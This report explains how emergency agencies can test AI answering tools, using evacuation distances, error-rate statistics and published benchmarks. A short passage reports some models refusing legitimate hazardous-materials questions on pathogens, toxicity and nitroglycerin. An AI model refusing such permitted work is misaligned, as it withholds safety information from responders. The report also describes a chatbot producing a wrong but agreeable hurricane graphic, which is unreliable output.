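# Checking AI-Generated Answers in Emergency Response, and the Evidence Needed Before Deployment

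## What answering tools do in an emergency, and why their answers are hard to check

An answering tool is software that replies in plain language to questions from responders. A responder here is anyone who acts on the reply in an emergency, including call-takers, incident commanders, field crews and emergency managers. Most of these tools run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Vendors offer the tools to emergency services and disaster agencies as a faster way to find information in material the agencies mostly hold already, such as response plans, chemical tables, shelter lists and incident logs. An agency that adopts one has to decide how far its staff may act on the replies, which depends on how often the replies are wrong and whether anybody would notice in time.

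### One question at a chlorine leak

Suppose a fire crew reaches a leaking chlorine cylinder at night and needs to know how far to evacuate. The crew can look this up in the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, a printed handbook that the transport authorities of the United States, Canada and Mexico publish for the first 15 minutes of an accident with hazardous cargo. Argonne National Laboratory's *Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances*, the technical report behind the 2024 edition, explains the two distances that the handbook lists for a small chlorine spill. Everyone except the responders should leave the area within 200 feet of the leak. Downwind, people should evacuate or shelter indoors out to 0.2 miles by day and 0.9 miles at night. The downwind zone is a square whose sides equal that distance, so the night zone covers about twenty times the area of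 the day zone.

To find the right number, the crew needs the substance's shipping name or its UN number (the international code on the placard), the wind direction, and whether the spill is small or large. A small spill is roughly one 55-gallon drum, one small cylinder, or a minor leak from a larger container. For large spills of chlorine and five other common chemicals, the crew also needs the container type and wind speed. The listed values can be useless if several tank cars rupture or a valley traps the gas.

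When an answering tool gets the same question, the first source of error is the question itself. "How far do we evacuate for a chlorine leak?" leaves out the size of the spill and the time of day. The tool can ask for the missing facts, which takes the crew some seconds, or fill them in with a default and risk returning the daytime distance at midnight. Even a correct UN number can be ambiguous. UN 1076 covers both phosgene and diphosgene, and diphosgene evaporates far less readily.

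The software then finds passages in approved documents or live feeds and gives them to the model before it answers. This step, called retrieval, can return the wrong row of a table, or the right row from the wrong year. For a large ammonia spill at night, the *Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances* in the 2000 guidebook gives a downwind distance of 0.7 miles, while the same table in another superseded edition gives 1.4 miles. The 2024 edition gives no distance there and instead refers readers to a second table, which sorts the distances by container and wind. Software that retrieves only the first page won't find the current distance, and it could use a clear but outdated figure from an old edition left on the agency's server.

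The model then writes the reply, and at this step it can hallucinate, meaning it produces a statement that neither its sources nor the facts support. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a market survey for the research organisation RAND, cautions that language models can fabricate content and cannot access an agency's databases or live feeds unless someone connects them. Retrieval makes fabrication less likely, but the model can still misread its source. The guidebook gives the isolation circle in feet and the downwind distance in miles in the same row. "Evacuate 200 feet" takes a real number from the correct row but attaches it to the wrong instruction. If the crew acted on it, people nearly a mile downwind could stay in the path of the gas. This is a critical error, which is a wrong or missing statement that could cause death, injury or a seriously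 misdirected response if someone acted on it.

Display is the last step, and it can still make a good answer misleading or hard to check. A phone screen may cut off the words "small spill, at night". A firefighter may read the figure over the radio without the word "downwind". The link to the source page may require a tap, which someone in heavy gloves is unlikely to make.

These errors are hard to catch because they look like correct answers. The figures 0.2 miles, 0.9 miles and 200 feet all appear in the same row of the same official table, and any of them sounds like competent advice in a fluent sentence. To tell which one is right, the crew has to open the guidebook, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. An agency can shorten this check, but if the crew skips it, the tool is their only source.

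An answer that matches the guidebook can also be wrong for the leak in front of the crew. Argonne's analysts simulated up to a million hypothetical accidents and set each distance in the guidebook at the 90th percentile, a compromise between protecting the public and the risks and costs of overreacting. In about one in ten of the simulated spills in a given category, the dangerous concentration therefore reaches farther than the printed distance. The type of transport (road or rail), wind speed, temperature and cloud cover can each change the safe distance by a factor of three or more. A benchmark built on the guidebook can test only whether an answer matches the book, not whether it fits a particular leak.

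### Seconds, minutes and hours

How much checking a responder can do depends mostly on the pace of the work, and emergency work runs at roughly three tempos.

Call-takers on an emergency line are talking with someone who is often badly frightened, and they have only seconds to use an answer on the screen before the conversation moves on. For most of the call, they don't have time to check it against a second document. Any check has to happen before the answer appears or be something the call-taker can take in at a glance.

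Incident commanders and hazardous-materials crews have minutes to act. The guidebook's 15-minute horizon and the chlorine question both fit this timescale. Someone has time to look up one page or radio one specialist, but probably not to do both for every answer. The agency also can't assume expertise. Argonne National Laboratory describes the guidebook's users as people who know law enforcement and public protection but are usually not experts on hazardous materials. Ambulance crews work sometimes at this pace and sometimes at the faster one. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 American emergency medical clinicians, from volunteer services to one of the country's largest fire departments, about technology and AI decision support in that kind of work.

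Planners in an emergency operations centre, from which agencies coordinate a large incident, work on a timescale of hours. Many are emergency managers, who work behind the scenes to divide resources and help organisations act together while first responders save lives at the scene, a distinction Jessica Jensen draws in RAND's *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026). Their questions are longer and vaguer. In Greenberg and Anderson's *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026), a report for the policy programme Aspen Digital, one manager disliked having to leaf through a 120-page plan during an incident. An expert in the same discussions suggested loading the plan and the latest situation report into an AI tool and asking which critical tasks are due today. A colleague has time to check such an answer against the plan before anyone acts on it.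 But a mistake that gets into the day's action plan reaches every crew that works from it, whereas a call-taker's mistake usually affects only one call.

The tempo depends on the task, and a single product can end up serving all three tempos. Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, interviewed 32 American professionals and collected 136 uses for AI in their work. An assistant that an agency bought for planners may well be open on the commander's tablet during a leak. Its approval for planning should not extend to incident command without a new review.

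### Permission to overrule the tool

Agencies and vendors often describe a person's power to override an answer, by rejecting or changing it, as the safeguard. In their account, the tool only advises and a person decides. Greenberg and Anderson include a version of this safeguard in their principles for adoption, under which AI supports human judgment and public officials remain accountable for decisions based on its output.

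Over-reliance is accepting a wrong machine answer, as when the crew clears 0.2 miles at night because the tool returned the daytime figure. Much of it comes from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's suggestion too much weight and stop looking for evidence against it. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a correct answer, as when the tool returns 0.9 miles but the commander remembers a smaller number from an earlier job and clears less. Training that only warns crews about machine errors may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so an agency needs to count both.

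Permission to override an answer does little for a responder who lacks the time or knowledge to recognize when to do so. Greenberg and Anderson describe a case where the reviewer has permission, time and knowledge. One jurisdiction uses a language model to assess its plans against established criteria, and an experienced planner validates the output, an approach the jurisdiction calls "trust but verify." The planner knows what a sound plan looks like and has the criteria at hand and the time to apply them. The chlorine crew has the same formal authority but almost none of the time or knowledge. The guidebook also reserves adjustments to its distances for technically qualified people, so a non-specialist who suspects that a distance is wrong has little to replace it with.

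Time alone is not enough to catch a wrong answer either. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes a case from October 2026, around the landfall of Hurricane Isaias on the Gulf Coast. A county emergency manager in Alabama wanted local organisations to focus on the risk to the county, so the manager asked a chatbot for a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike, and published it. The graphic was wrong. The manager was free to discard it but evidently did not see the error. A meteorologist noticed it only after the graphic was public, and telephoned Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. According to Myers, the chatbot had done what the manager wanted. That is part of the problem, because people have little reason to doubt a graphic that suits their purpose.

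### What agencies already use

Emergency staff already use language models, although procedures for doing so are not settled. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Aspen Digital held workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 governments, nonprofits, universities and intergovernmental bodies. When Greenberg and Anderson asked how participants used AI in their current work, they mentioned language models most often, for research, note-taking, translation, summaries and incident action planning. Some used a model that their organisation had approved. Others, or their staff, used personal accounts. Participants who used personal accounts themselves said they entered only public information because they did not fully understand where their data went. Bittle found that most emergency management agencies bar staff from using generative AI, but most experts believe that staff in state and local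 offices use it widely anyway. When staff use AI despite a ban, the agency is still exposed to its errors but has no record of them.

The managers worried about accuracy, privacy and the loss of human judgment. In particular, they feared that less experienced staff would miss errors in a model's output and base recommendations on them. This is the override problem again, and it is worst for the people who could gain most from the help. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, so many offices have no senior planner to check the answer.

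Participants also described gains. One state official uses an internal language model to prepare requests for federal disaster declarations and has cut the work from several days to hours. Another jurisdiction cut its contract support costs by more than 90 percent on a document-heavy administrative process. Both tasks are paperwork done under the least time pressure, and the figures measure time or money, not the number of mistakes in the drafts. The sample is also small and consists of people Aspen Digital brought together to discuss AI, so although it is a good guide to what practitioners want and fear, it is a poor guide to how common any practice is.

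### What vendors sell

For a RAND survey, Jensen and colleagues gathered 1,892 candidate products between October 2025 and March 2026 and narrowed them to 1,179 from 717 companies. The products range from drones to flood forecasts, and only some are answering tools. The group closest to answering tools is what the survey calls AI decision assistants, such as Juvare AI Assistant, PRATUS and COBRA KAI. These answer plain-language questions about an agency's operational data, draft briefings and summarise incidents. Some are built into platforms that operations centres already run, so an agency can acquire an answering tool through a software update without having set out to choose one.

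A quarter of the 1,179 products were made for emergency management, and another 24 percent had some record of use in it. General-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which were not designed specifically for emergencies, made up 48 percent. Among products for the response phase, the general-purpose share was 28 percent. Jensen and colleagues do not assume that a purpose-built product is better, and the chlorine case supports them because users cannot tell from a specialist label which edition of the guidebook the answers are based on.

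Buyers get little help from outside assurance. Vendors claimed to follow one of the two main AI governance standards, the international ISO/IEC 42001 or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, for fewer than 1 percent of products. Only the ISO standard lets an independent auditor certify the claim, and the certificate covers how a company manages its AI, not how often the tool gives the wrong distance. About 78 percent of the products also need a continuous internet connection, which disasters tend to cut.

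Nearly three-quarters of the products had documented deployments at several sites or around the world, but Jensen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of performance. They relied almost entirely on public information, much of it from the vendors, and did not observe how any product performed in use. Their co-author Glen Woodbury said in RAND's podcast that a product that is capable in other settings is not necessarily an operational capability for emergency management. Both the RAND and the Aspen Digital reports come from a Markle Foundation initiative to spread AI in this field, so their reservations deserve some weight. Jensen and colleagues are still seeking funding to research several questions, including whether large language models can effectively support emergency management tasks.

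## Setting the tolerable error rate and the number of test questions needed to show it

An agency has to decide what error rate it could accept before it tests an answering tool. If it waits for the results, someone will find a reason to accept whatever score the tool got, such as 96 percent correct. The limit also determines how many questions the test needs. Showing fewer than one critical error in a thousand answers takes about ten times as many questions as showing fewer than one in a hundred.

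### Listing the questions and grading the harm

The agency starts by listing the questions staff may ask the tool. For chemical leaks, much of the list already exists. In *Simulation Analysis of Operation Respond in a Field Setting*, Mathur (1997) evaluated a cargo database for fire and police crews and set out what a crew needs to know: what protective gear to wear, whether to evacuate or close a road, whether to put water on a fire, and how to contain the release and dispose of the spill. Crews use the answers to decide on public warnings, protective actions and the all-clear. An agency can add questions from its own radio and call logs. The tool is approved to answer only the questions on the list.

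The next step is to grade each question by what would happen if the answer were wrong, came late or left something out. For the chlorine leak, the grades might look like this:

| Question | Wrong answer | Late answer | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far downwind do we evacuate? | Critical: people stay in the gas | Critical: the gas arrives first | Critical: the crew clears only the inner circle |
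| What gear do we need to approach? | Critical: firefighters breathe chlorine | Serious: the leak continues | Critical: the crew goes in without an item |
| Can residents go home? | Critical: people return to the gas | Minor: people wait longer | Critical: residents return to unventilated rooms |
| How do we dispose of the residue? | Serious: injury or pollution later | Minor | Serious |
| Which form records the spill? | Minor | Minor | Minor |

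Here, a missing fact means one left out of a reply that looks complete. If the tool returns an explicit refusal instead, the crew loses some time and opens the guidebook.

The harm from a delay depends on the task. *Effect of a Mobile App on Prehospital Medication Errors* (Siebert, Bloudeau and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that each minute saved in preparing emergency drugs may raise a patient's odds of survival by 9 percent. A tool that is always right but takes two minutes could do harm during drug preparation, while the same delay would be acceptable before an all-clear.

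Overcautious answers do harm too. If the tool returns chlorine's night distance at noon, the crew clears about twenty times the area it needs to. Mathur (1998), in *Appraisal of the Operation Respond Emergency Information System (OREIS)*, puts the cost of an evacuation at about $1,000 per person at the time, and describes an incident in which police began clearing an area before the fire department identified the cargo as corn oil. Needless evacuation should usually be graded as less severe than exposure to gas, but if the agency doesn't grade it at all, a tool could pass by always returning the largest distance in the table.

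### What an average hides

An average error rate can hide large differences between drugs, as a randomised trial by Siebert and colleagues shows. They asked 150 Swiss paramedics to each prepare four drugs during a simulated cardiac arrest in an 18-month-old child. The paramedics who used conventional methods got 62.8 percent of the doses wrong overall, but the error rate was 19.7 percent for dextrose and 100 percent for sodium bicarbonate, which none of 76 paramedics prepared correctly.

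The same thing can happen with an answering tool that gets 980 of 1,000 test questions right. If 40 of the questions ask for evacuation distances and all 20 errors fall among them, the tool is wrong on half of the distances and still scores 98 percent. Similarly, with partial credit, a reply that contains four of five required facts earns 80 percent even if the fifth is the evacuation distance. So an agency needs a separate limit for each grade of harm, and for the critical grade it should count answers with a critical error instead of averaging points.

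### Current practice or a fixed limit

The tolerable error rate can be a fixed limit, such as critical errors in fewer than 1 percent of answers, or the error rate of crews working without the tool.

The Swiss trial is a good argument for the comparison. Half the paramedics used a phone app, with no AI in it, that helps with children's doses. They got 5.7 percent of doses wrong and finished preparing each drug about 40 seconds sooner than the others. A fixed limit of 1 percent would have rejected the app and left crews with a method that had about eleven times the error rate. The trial somewhat overstates the app's benefit, since the paramedics had five minutes of training on it immediately beforehand, but the gap is so wide that the app could do much worse in real use and still reduce errors.

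The same numbers show why a comparison can be too lenient. A tool that got 30 percent of doses wrong would easily beat the conventional method, but few agencies would want to defend it after a child's death. A fixed limit also guards against repeated errors. A tool with one bad passage in its files can give the same wrong distance to everyone who asks, whereas crews working from a book make different mistakes on different nights. The agency can also use the limit to estimate how many errors to expect. If its crews ask 500 critical questions a year, an error rate of 1 percent means about five critical errors a year, and 0.1 percent means one every two years.

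A fixed limit is often the only choice, because hardly anyone has measured how well crews do now. At a chemical leak they rely on a book, a phone call or somebody's memory. According to Firehouse's *Hazmatology*, the *Emergency Response Guidebook* is the only reference many responders will have at an incident. CHEMTREC, which runs an advice line for chemical emergencies, describes the book as a starting point until more detailed information or trained people are available. In the Swedish interview study *Situation awareness of emergency response centre personnel during chemical incidents*, call-takers recognised chemical incidents largely by gut feeling. None of these sources gives an error rate, and there seems to be no published count of how often crews read the wrong distance from the guidebook or get wrong advice by phone.

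Mathur's 1996 field tests timed the response to staged leaks at two rail yards and a truck terminal, once with the database and once without it. In Atlanta, the crew without it used the guidebook and a chemical reference program, and reached protective action nine minutes after reading the placard. With the database, only the chemical's identity had arrived within four minutes of the reading, according to the time log, though Mathur credits the database with response advice by then. The advice on protective action came 9 to 11 minutes after the reading, so the database saved no time on the decision that mattered. The commander had waited five minutes before asking for this advice, probably unaware that the dispatcher could supply it. The whole chlorine exercise near Buffalo took 65 minutes without the database and 45 with it.

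These figures are a weak baseline. Each condition was tested once, and the crews with the database had also received extra training. Timing ended when the commander felt confident in the information, so the tests did not measure how often that confidence was justified. Mathur's later interviews add only the opinions of about a dozen responders, who rated the guidebook's reliability as fair and Chemtrec's as good to very good.

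*Quantitative Study on Human Error in Emergency Activities* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the probability of human error at a chemical road accident as 0.77 percent for identification and reconnaissance and 0.05 percent for evacuation and isolation. The study did not count errors. It took standard values from a human-reliability method and adjusted them using 54 Chinese accident reports. If an agency adopted 0.05 percent as its tolerable error rate, it would need about 6,000 faultless answers to show that a system met it, even though no one has observed that rate in human responders.

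An agency can measure its own baseline by having crews answer the same questions as the tool, within the same time limit, using the guidebook and the phone. It should use its own staff, because the tool's benefit may depend on their training. *The Use of PediSTAT Application by Paramedics Working in Saudi Arabia* found fewer dosing errors with an app than with conventional methods, but among paramedics who already held a paediatric life support certificate, the difference could have been due to chance.

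This comparison needs a much larger sample when current practice is already good. Siebert and colleagues calculated that 56 paramedics per group would be enough to detect a fall in errors from 60 to 30 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper on the statistics of AI safety tests, calculates that an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent requires about 3,700 questions per group.

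If the agency has measured the error rates of both the tool and current practice, it should give that comparison more weight than a round-number limit, provided it compares the tool with the best simple alternative it could buy. A language model that helps with children's drug doses has to have an error rate below the 5.7 percent of an ordinary app, not just below the 62.8 percent of mental arithmetic. If nobody has measured current practice, the agency has to use a fixed limit, and it needs to know how many test questions would show that a tool meets it.

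### The rule of three

Suppose a tool makes a critical error in a share p of its answers, and the test questions are independent of each other. The chance that one answer is free of critical error is 1 − p, and the chance that n answers in a row are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

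(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought this "rule of three" to surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Surgeons were then publishing series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged major blood vessel. Eypasch applied the rule to those series and found them compatible with a true risk of anywhere from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the number of patients, so the small series had established very little about safety.

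For an answering tool, about 300 faultless answers support a claim of under 1 percent, and about 3,000 support a claim of under 0.1 percent. If the test turns up one critical error, the agency has to find the error rate at which a run with no errors or one error would happen 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

This gives roughly p ≈ 4.74/n, which raises the 300 to 473. The exact numbers are:

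| Critical errors in the test | Questions to show under 5% | Questions to show under 1% | Questions to show under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

The shortest test, which allows no errors in 299 answers, is often a poor choice because it can fail good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the 1 percent limit, has about a one in four chance of failing. If the agency plans for 473 questions and allows one error, that chance falls to about 8 percent.

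The agency has to choose between these designs before it starts. If it begins with 299 questions and adds another 174 to reach 473 whenever it sees one error, a tool with a true error rate of 1 percent will pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. Lee (2026) avoided this problem in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*. Lee's software processed 299 of 299 long inputs without error, then 298 of 299 new ones on a different machine. The second result missed the 99 percent target. Lee then drew a separate sample of 473, fixed in advance, of which the software got 472 right, and reported all three results.

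The 95 percent confidence level is a convention, and an agency may want stronger evidence for the most serious questions. Kaur bases the amount of evidence on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the agency thinks a tool's error rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or an acceptable 0.5 percent, and considers adopting the bad tool 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying the good one. It should then adopt the tool only once the odds that it is the bad one have fallen to 1 to 100. A correct answer is about 1.005 times (0.995/0.99) as likely to come from the good tool as from the bad one, so reaching those odds takes 915 correct answers in a row. For error rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it takes about 9,200. The agency has to choose the factor of 100 itself, based on its own judgment of the harm, but writing it down at least lets others challenge it.

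### A perfect score on 200 answers

Published tests of disaster questions are much smaller than this. In one of the larger ones, *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), people scored 200 written answers from each model, 25 for each of eight types of disaster. If a model had made no critical errors in its 200 answers, the upper bound on its overall critical error rate would be about 1.5 percent.

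For a single type of disaster, a perfect score on 25 questions gives an upper bound of about 11 percent on the rate of critical errors. The rule of three gives 12 percent because it is a rough approximation below about 30 questions. A hazardous-materials team, which cares mainly about technological disasters, could therefore still see a critical error in one answer out of nine. To show a rate under 1 percent for each type separately, the test would need 299 faultless answers per type, or 2,392 in all. For 95 percent confidence that all eight bounds hold at once, a simple correction raises this to 505 per type, or 4,040 in all. Scoring them all would take about 340 hours at five minutes of expert time per answer.

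Most agencies don't have the resources for that, but they can shorten the list of critical questions the tool may answer and spend their scoring time on those questions. Some critical questions also have a limited set of correct answers. The guidebook's distance table has a fixed number of rows, so an agency could test every row instead of a sample. It would still have to sample the ways a tired firefighter might phrase the question.

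### What weakens the bound

All of these numbers hold only if the questions are independent. An agency that writes 12 sentences and swaps 25 chemical names into each has 300 questions, but a tool that misreads one of the sentences will probably misread it for many of the chemicals. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics and divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group of near-duplicates and ρ runs from 0, if results within a group are unrelated, to 1, if they all pass or fail together. With groups of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 questions then count as about 88, and a test with no errors puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 3.4 percent instead of 1 percent. This correction is rough, and Kaur recommends a model that estimates the clustering directly for any figure the agency plans to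 publish.

Test questions may also differ from real ones. A clean test limits the error rate only for questions like those in the test, and Kaur points out that without some evidence linking test questions to real ones, it sets no limit on the error rate in use. Even small differences can matter. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) tested 60 models on 1,171 exam questions and found that the best models scored lower when the questions were slightly changed. Chen and colleagues used a language model to turn short search queries into well-formed questions, each tied to a passage known to contain the answer, but a crew at a leak is more likely to type "chlorine how far". The safest source of test questions is therefore the agency's own records, with the abbreviations and missing details left in.

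Scoring errors also loosen the bound. If scorers notice only two of every three critical errors, finding none in 300 answers puts the upper bound on the true rate at 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Answer keys can be wrong too. When Chen and colleagues had experts independently solve 1,000 of their multiple-choice questions, the experts matched the key on 954. Either the experts or the key were wrong on the other 46, and a disagreement rate of 4.6 percent would obscure an error rate of 1 percent unless someone resolved each case.

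For some questions, experts' tools give different answers. *Alternative Risk Assessment for Dangerous Chemicals in South Korea Regulation* compared three programs that model chemical releases. For hydrogen chloride they gave damage distances of about 4,340, 570 and 1,030 metres, and for nitric acid about 100, 1,500 and 340 metres. An agency can score an AI tool on such a question only after choosing a reference, such as the current edition of the guidebook, and deciding how far an answer may differ from it. Siebert and colleagues counted a dose as wrong if it was more than 10 percent off, and checked that the app's advantage held with margins of up to 50 percent. Agencies could likewise set a margin for distances and check whether their results hold with wider ones.

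Finally, the bound applies only to the version and set-up that the agency tested. The one failure Lee saw on a new machine could have been chance, since two errors in 1,071 inputs are compatible with a single underlying error rate. But Lee never found the cause and recommends a fresh test on the equipment that will run the software. The agency also has to test again if the vendor replaces the language model or the agency loads a new edition of the guidebook, because the 300 faultless answers came from a different version of the tool.

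## Testing the answers against known correct ones

Researchers have already tested language models on thousands of disaster and chemical-safety questions. Their results show which kinds of question models tend to get wrong, which can help an agency choose questions for its own test, especially if it can include only a few hundred. The published scores can't show that a particular tool meets the agency's limit, because they come from tests on other documents and usually on older models.

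### The right passage, alone and among distractors

Chen and colleagues assembled 2,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 open ones, spread evenly over eight types of disaster, and put them to 20 models. Every model answered under three conditions: from memory, with the passage that contains the answer, and with that passage shuffled among four distractors. The distractors ranged from a highly relevant passage to one that had nothing to do with the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice questions overall:

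| What GPT-5.2 had to work with | Multiple-choice questions right | Key points covered in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but its memory | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| The right passage | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| The right passage and four distractors | 96.7% | 93.5% |

Out of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 got about 137 wrong from memory and 7 wrong when given the right passage. When distractors were added alongside that passage, it got 66 wrong. The wrong options were often close to the truth, such as a different magnitude for the same earthquake.

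Access to the right passage mattered more than the choice of model. Qwen-3-8B, a free model small enough to run on an agency's own computers, got about 227 questions wrong when answering from memory. It got 7 wrong with the right passage, the same as GPT-5.2, and 75 with the distractors.

In both conditions with documents, however, the researchers had already found the right passage. A real tool has to find it first. *DisastIR* (Yin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 retrieval models on 48 kinds of disaster search, and no model was best at all of them. An agency should therefore log which passages the software retrieves for each test question and score retrieval separately. If retrieval finds the right page for 95 percent of questions and the model answers 99 percent of those correctly, the tool gets about 94 percent right. A perfect language model would add only about one point, so the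 agency should work on its search software and files instead.

### Answers that leave something out

For the open questions, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the correct answer a model included. Experts split each of 200 reference answers into key points, each a single fact, with an average of 4.4 per answer. People then checked which of these facts appeared in the model's answer, in whatever wording. For an answer a and a set K of key points,

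Coverage(a) = (1/|K|) × Σ I(k in a), summed over every k in K

where |K| is the number of key points, and I is 1 if the answer contains key point k and 0 if it doesn't. In one of their examples, the reference answer about a hurricane has three key points: flooding in coastal towns, power cuts to 200,000 households, and road closures. A model that mentions only the flooding gets a coverage of one third, although everything it wrote is true.

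Omissions are dangerous because the reader can't see them. A crew can at least check a wrong downwind distance against the guidebook, but if a fluent answer gives no distance, they have nothing to check and may not know that it should include one. Chen and colleagues found that even GPT-5.2 sometimes got the general account right but left out the quantities.

An average coverage of 93.5 percent doesn't show how many answers were incomplete. Each answer had 4.4 key points to cover on average, so the figure could mean that 6.5 percent of answers covered none of them and the rest were complete, or that nearly 29 percent of answers each missed one. This is another reason for the agency to count answers with critical errors instead of averaging points.

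Coverage also doesn't penalize false statements. An answer that contains all the key points and one invented distance still scores 100 percent, so scorers need to count wrong statements separately. The instructions for the distractor condition also told each model to pick a single passage and answer from it. That suits a question with one source, but for a large ammonia spill the current guidebook refers readers from one table to another, and this test would not show whether a model can follow that reference.

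Adding documents can make answers worse. Gemma-7B, a small Google model, covered 72.9 percent of the key points without any documents and 69.7 percent when given the right passage and the four distractors.

### Chemical emergencies from memory

*ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tests models on situations closer to the chlorine leak, using the 1,035 hazardous chemicals in the 2024 *Emergency Response Guidebook*. For a sample of 100 chemicals, it compares six models' advice on fire, health, public safety, protective clothing, spills and first aid with the guidebook's. It also includes 865 multiple-choice questions from public online quizzes on hazardous materials. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 52.7 percent on the advice and 63.9 percent on the quizzes.

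These scores are poor, but the six models answered without a guidebook, and newer models have since replaced them all. A tool with retrieval would have the relevant page. The results are therefore better evidence against using a general chatbot without reference documents than against using a tool that searches approved ones.

The errors in quantities are still worth testing for. When the guidebook's advice included a number, the models gave a number of the right kind, such as a length or a time, in only 20 percent of cases. For the numbers they did give, Surana and colleagues calculated the mean absolute relative error:

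MARE = (1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the guidebook's value, ŷᵢ is the model's value and n is the number of values. GPT-4o had the lowest error, 2.0, so its numbers were off by twice the correct value on average. ChemLLM, a model trained for chemistry, had an error of 120.

Relative error is a bad measure for evacuation distances. If the guidebook gives 330 feet and the model gives 0, the relative error is 1, the maximum for a distance that is too short. If the model gives 1,320 feet, the error is 3. Averages of 2.0 and 120 must therefore come mostly from overestimates, and a tool that sometimes gave dangerously short distances could still score well. An agency should count distances that are too short separately from those that are too long.

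A language model graded each reply as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and an emergency medical technician who co-wrote the paper checked some of the grades. The technician, who had hazardous-materials training and five years in the field, graded 96 replies (the published percentages imply 96 from each of three models) and agreed with the grading model on 94.8 percent of those from Phi-4, 88.5 percent from Llama 3.1 and 76.0 percent from GPT-4o. This is a weak check because it relied on one person, who had also helped to write the test. Phi-4's average scores also differ sharply between the main results and this sample. In the main results, it scored lowest of all six models for its advice, at 25.2 percent, but in this sample it scored highest of the three, with 86.5 percent from the grading model and 84.4 percent from the technician. Until someone explains the difference, the ranking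 of the models deserves little weight.

### What newer models get right

Models from 2026 do much better on this kind of material, although unevenly. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in April and May on the rules for shipping dangerous goods, which use the same UN numbers as the guidebook. Answering from memory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 95.8 percent on multiple-choice questions from a training course. The paper estimates that people taking the course average 83.8 percent, also from memory. Part of that figure is reconstructed because the course platform doesn't record failing scores.

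Gemini scored 86.0 percent on written answers and 89.6 percent on lookups in the list of dangerous goods. In those lookups, it scored 100 percent on UN numbers and main hazard classes but only 51.5 percent on stowage codes, which set conditions such as keeping a substance away from heat or living quarters. When asked which section of the rules contained an answer, it was right 36.8 percent of the time. A responder who asks a model without retrieval where to check its answer will therefore often look in the wrong section.

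Most of the paper's authors work for NCB Hazcheck, which sells training and compliance services for dangerous goods, so they have some interest in finding that models still need expert supervision. But they also found that web search improved three small models by an average of 25 points on the lookups, with GPT-5.4 Mini rising from 32.2 to 81.9 percent. On average, search made no difference to scores on the multiple-choice questions.

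Some models also refused legitimate questions. Two Claude models declined to answer four questions, on subjects including pathogens and toxicity by inhalation, and GPT-5.5 declined one on nitroglycerin. Hazardous-materials crews mostly ask about subjects like these, so the agency's test needs to include questions that sound alarming out of context.

Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, tested still newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked 156 questions about a database of 2.3 million American wildfires. Without access to the database, none of the six main models got more than 16 percent right. When they could query it, all six got at least 88 percent right, and the four commercial models got 99.4 to 100 percent. The other two made 35 errors between them, 30 of which came from guessing the database's date format. Those two also did worse when the researchers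 replaced the database's terms with everyday words, though only one of the drops was clearly larger than chance.

The same models did badly when the extra material was only similar to what they needed. Zhao and colleagues asked them to predict the next day's staffing at a fire and gave them up to six comparable days from earlier fires. The examples made five of the six models less accurate, and no model was more accurate than simply repeating today's number. An agency should likewise test a simple alternative, such as a keyword search of the guidebook, on the same questions as the tool.

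The best current models are close to perfect on clean questions that only require looking something up in a source they can reach. The agency would therefore learn little from a local test made up mainly of such questions. More of its test questions should involve awkward wording, messy files and missing information.

### Citations and decisions

Planners often ask for a summary of many documents and rely on its citations to check it. Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025), in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, built software that groups documents about a crisis, writes questions about them and answers the questions with citations. They ran it on 1,117 documents about 13 events, including floods, storms and conflicts. People then checked 130 answers, which contained 983 claims and 1,146 citations.

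The checkers found that 76.3 percent of individual citations supported the claim they were attached to (citation precision), and another 5.9 percent partly supported it. The citations for 76.4 percent of claims, taken together, fully supported them (citation recall), and another 5.9 percent of claims had partial support. The paper's table therefore leaves about 18 percent of claims unsupported, while its text gives 13 percent. With between seven and eight claims per answer, either figure means one or more unsupported claims in an average answer.

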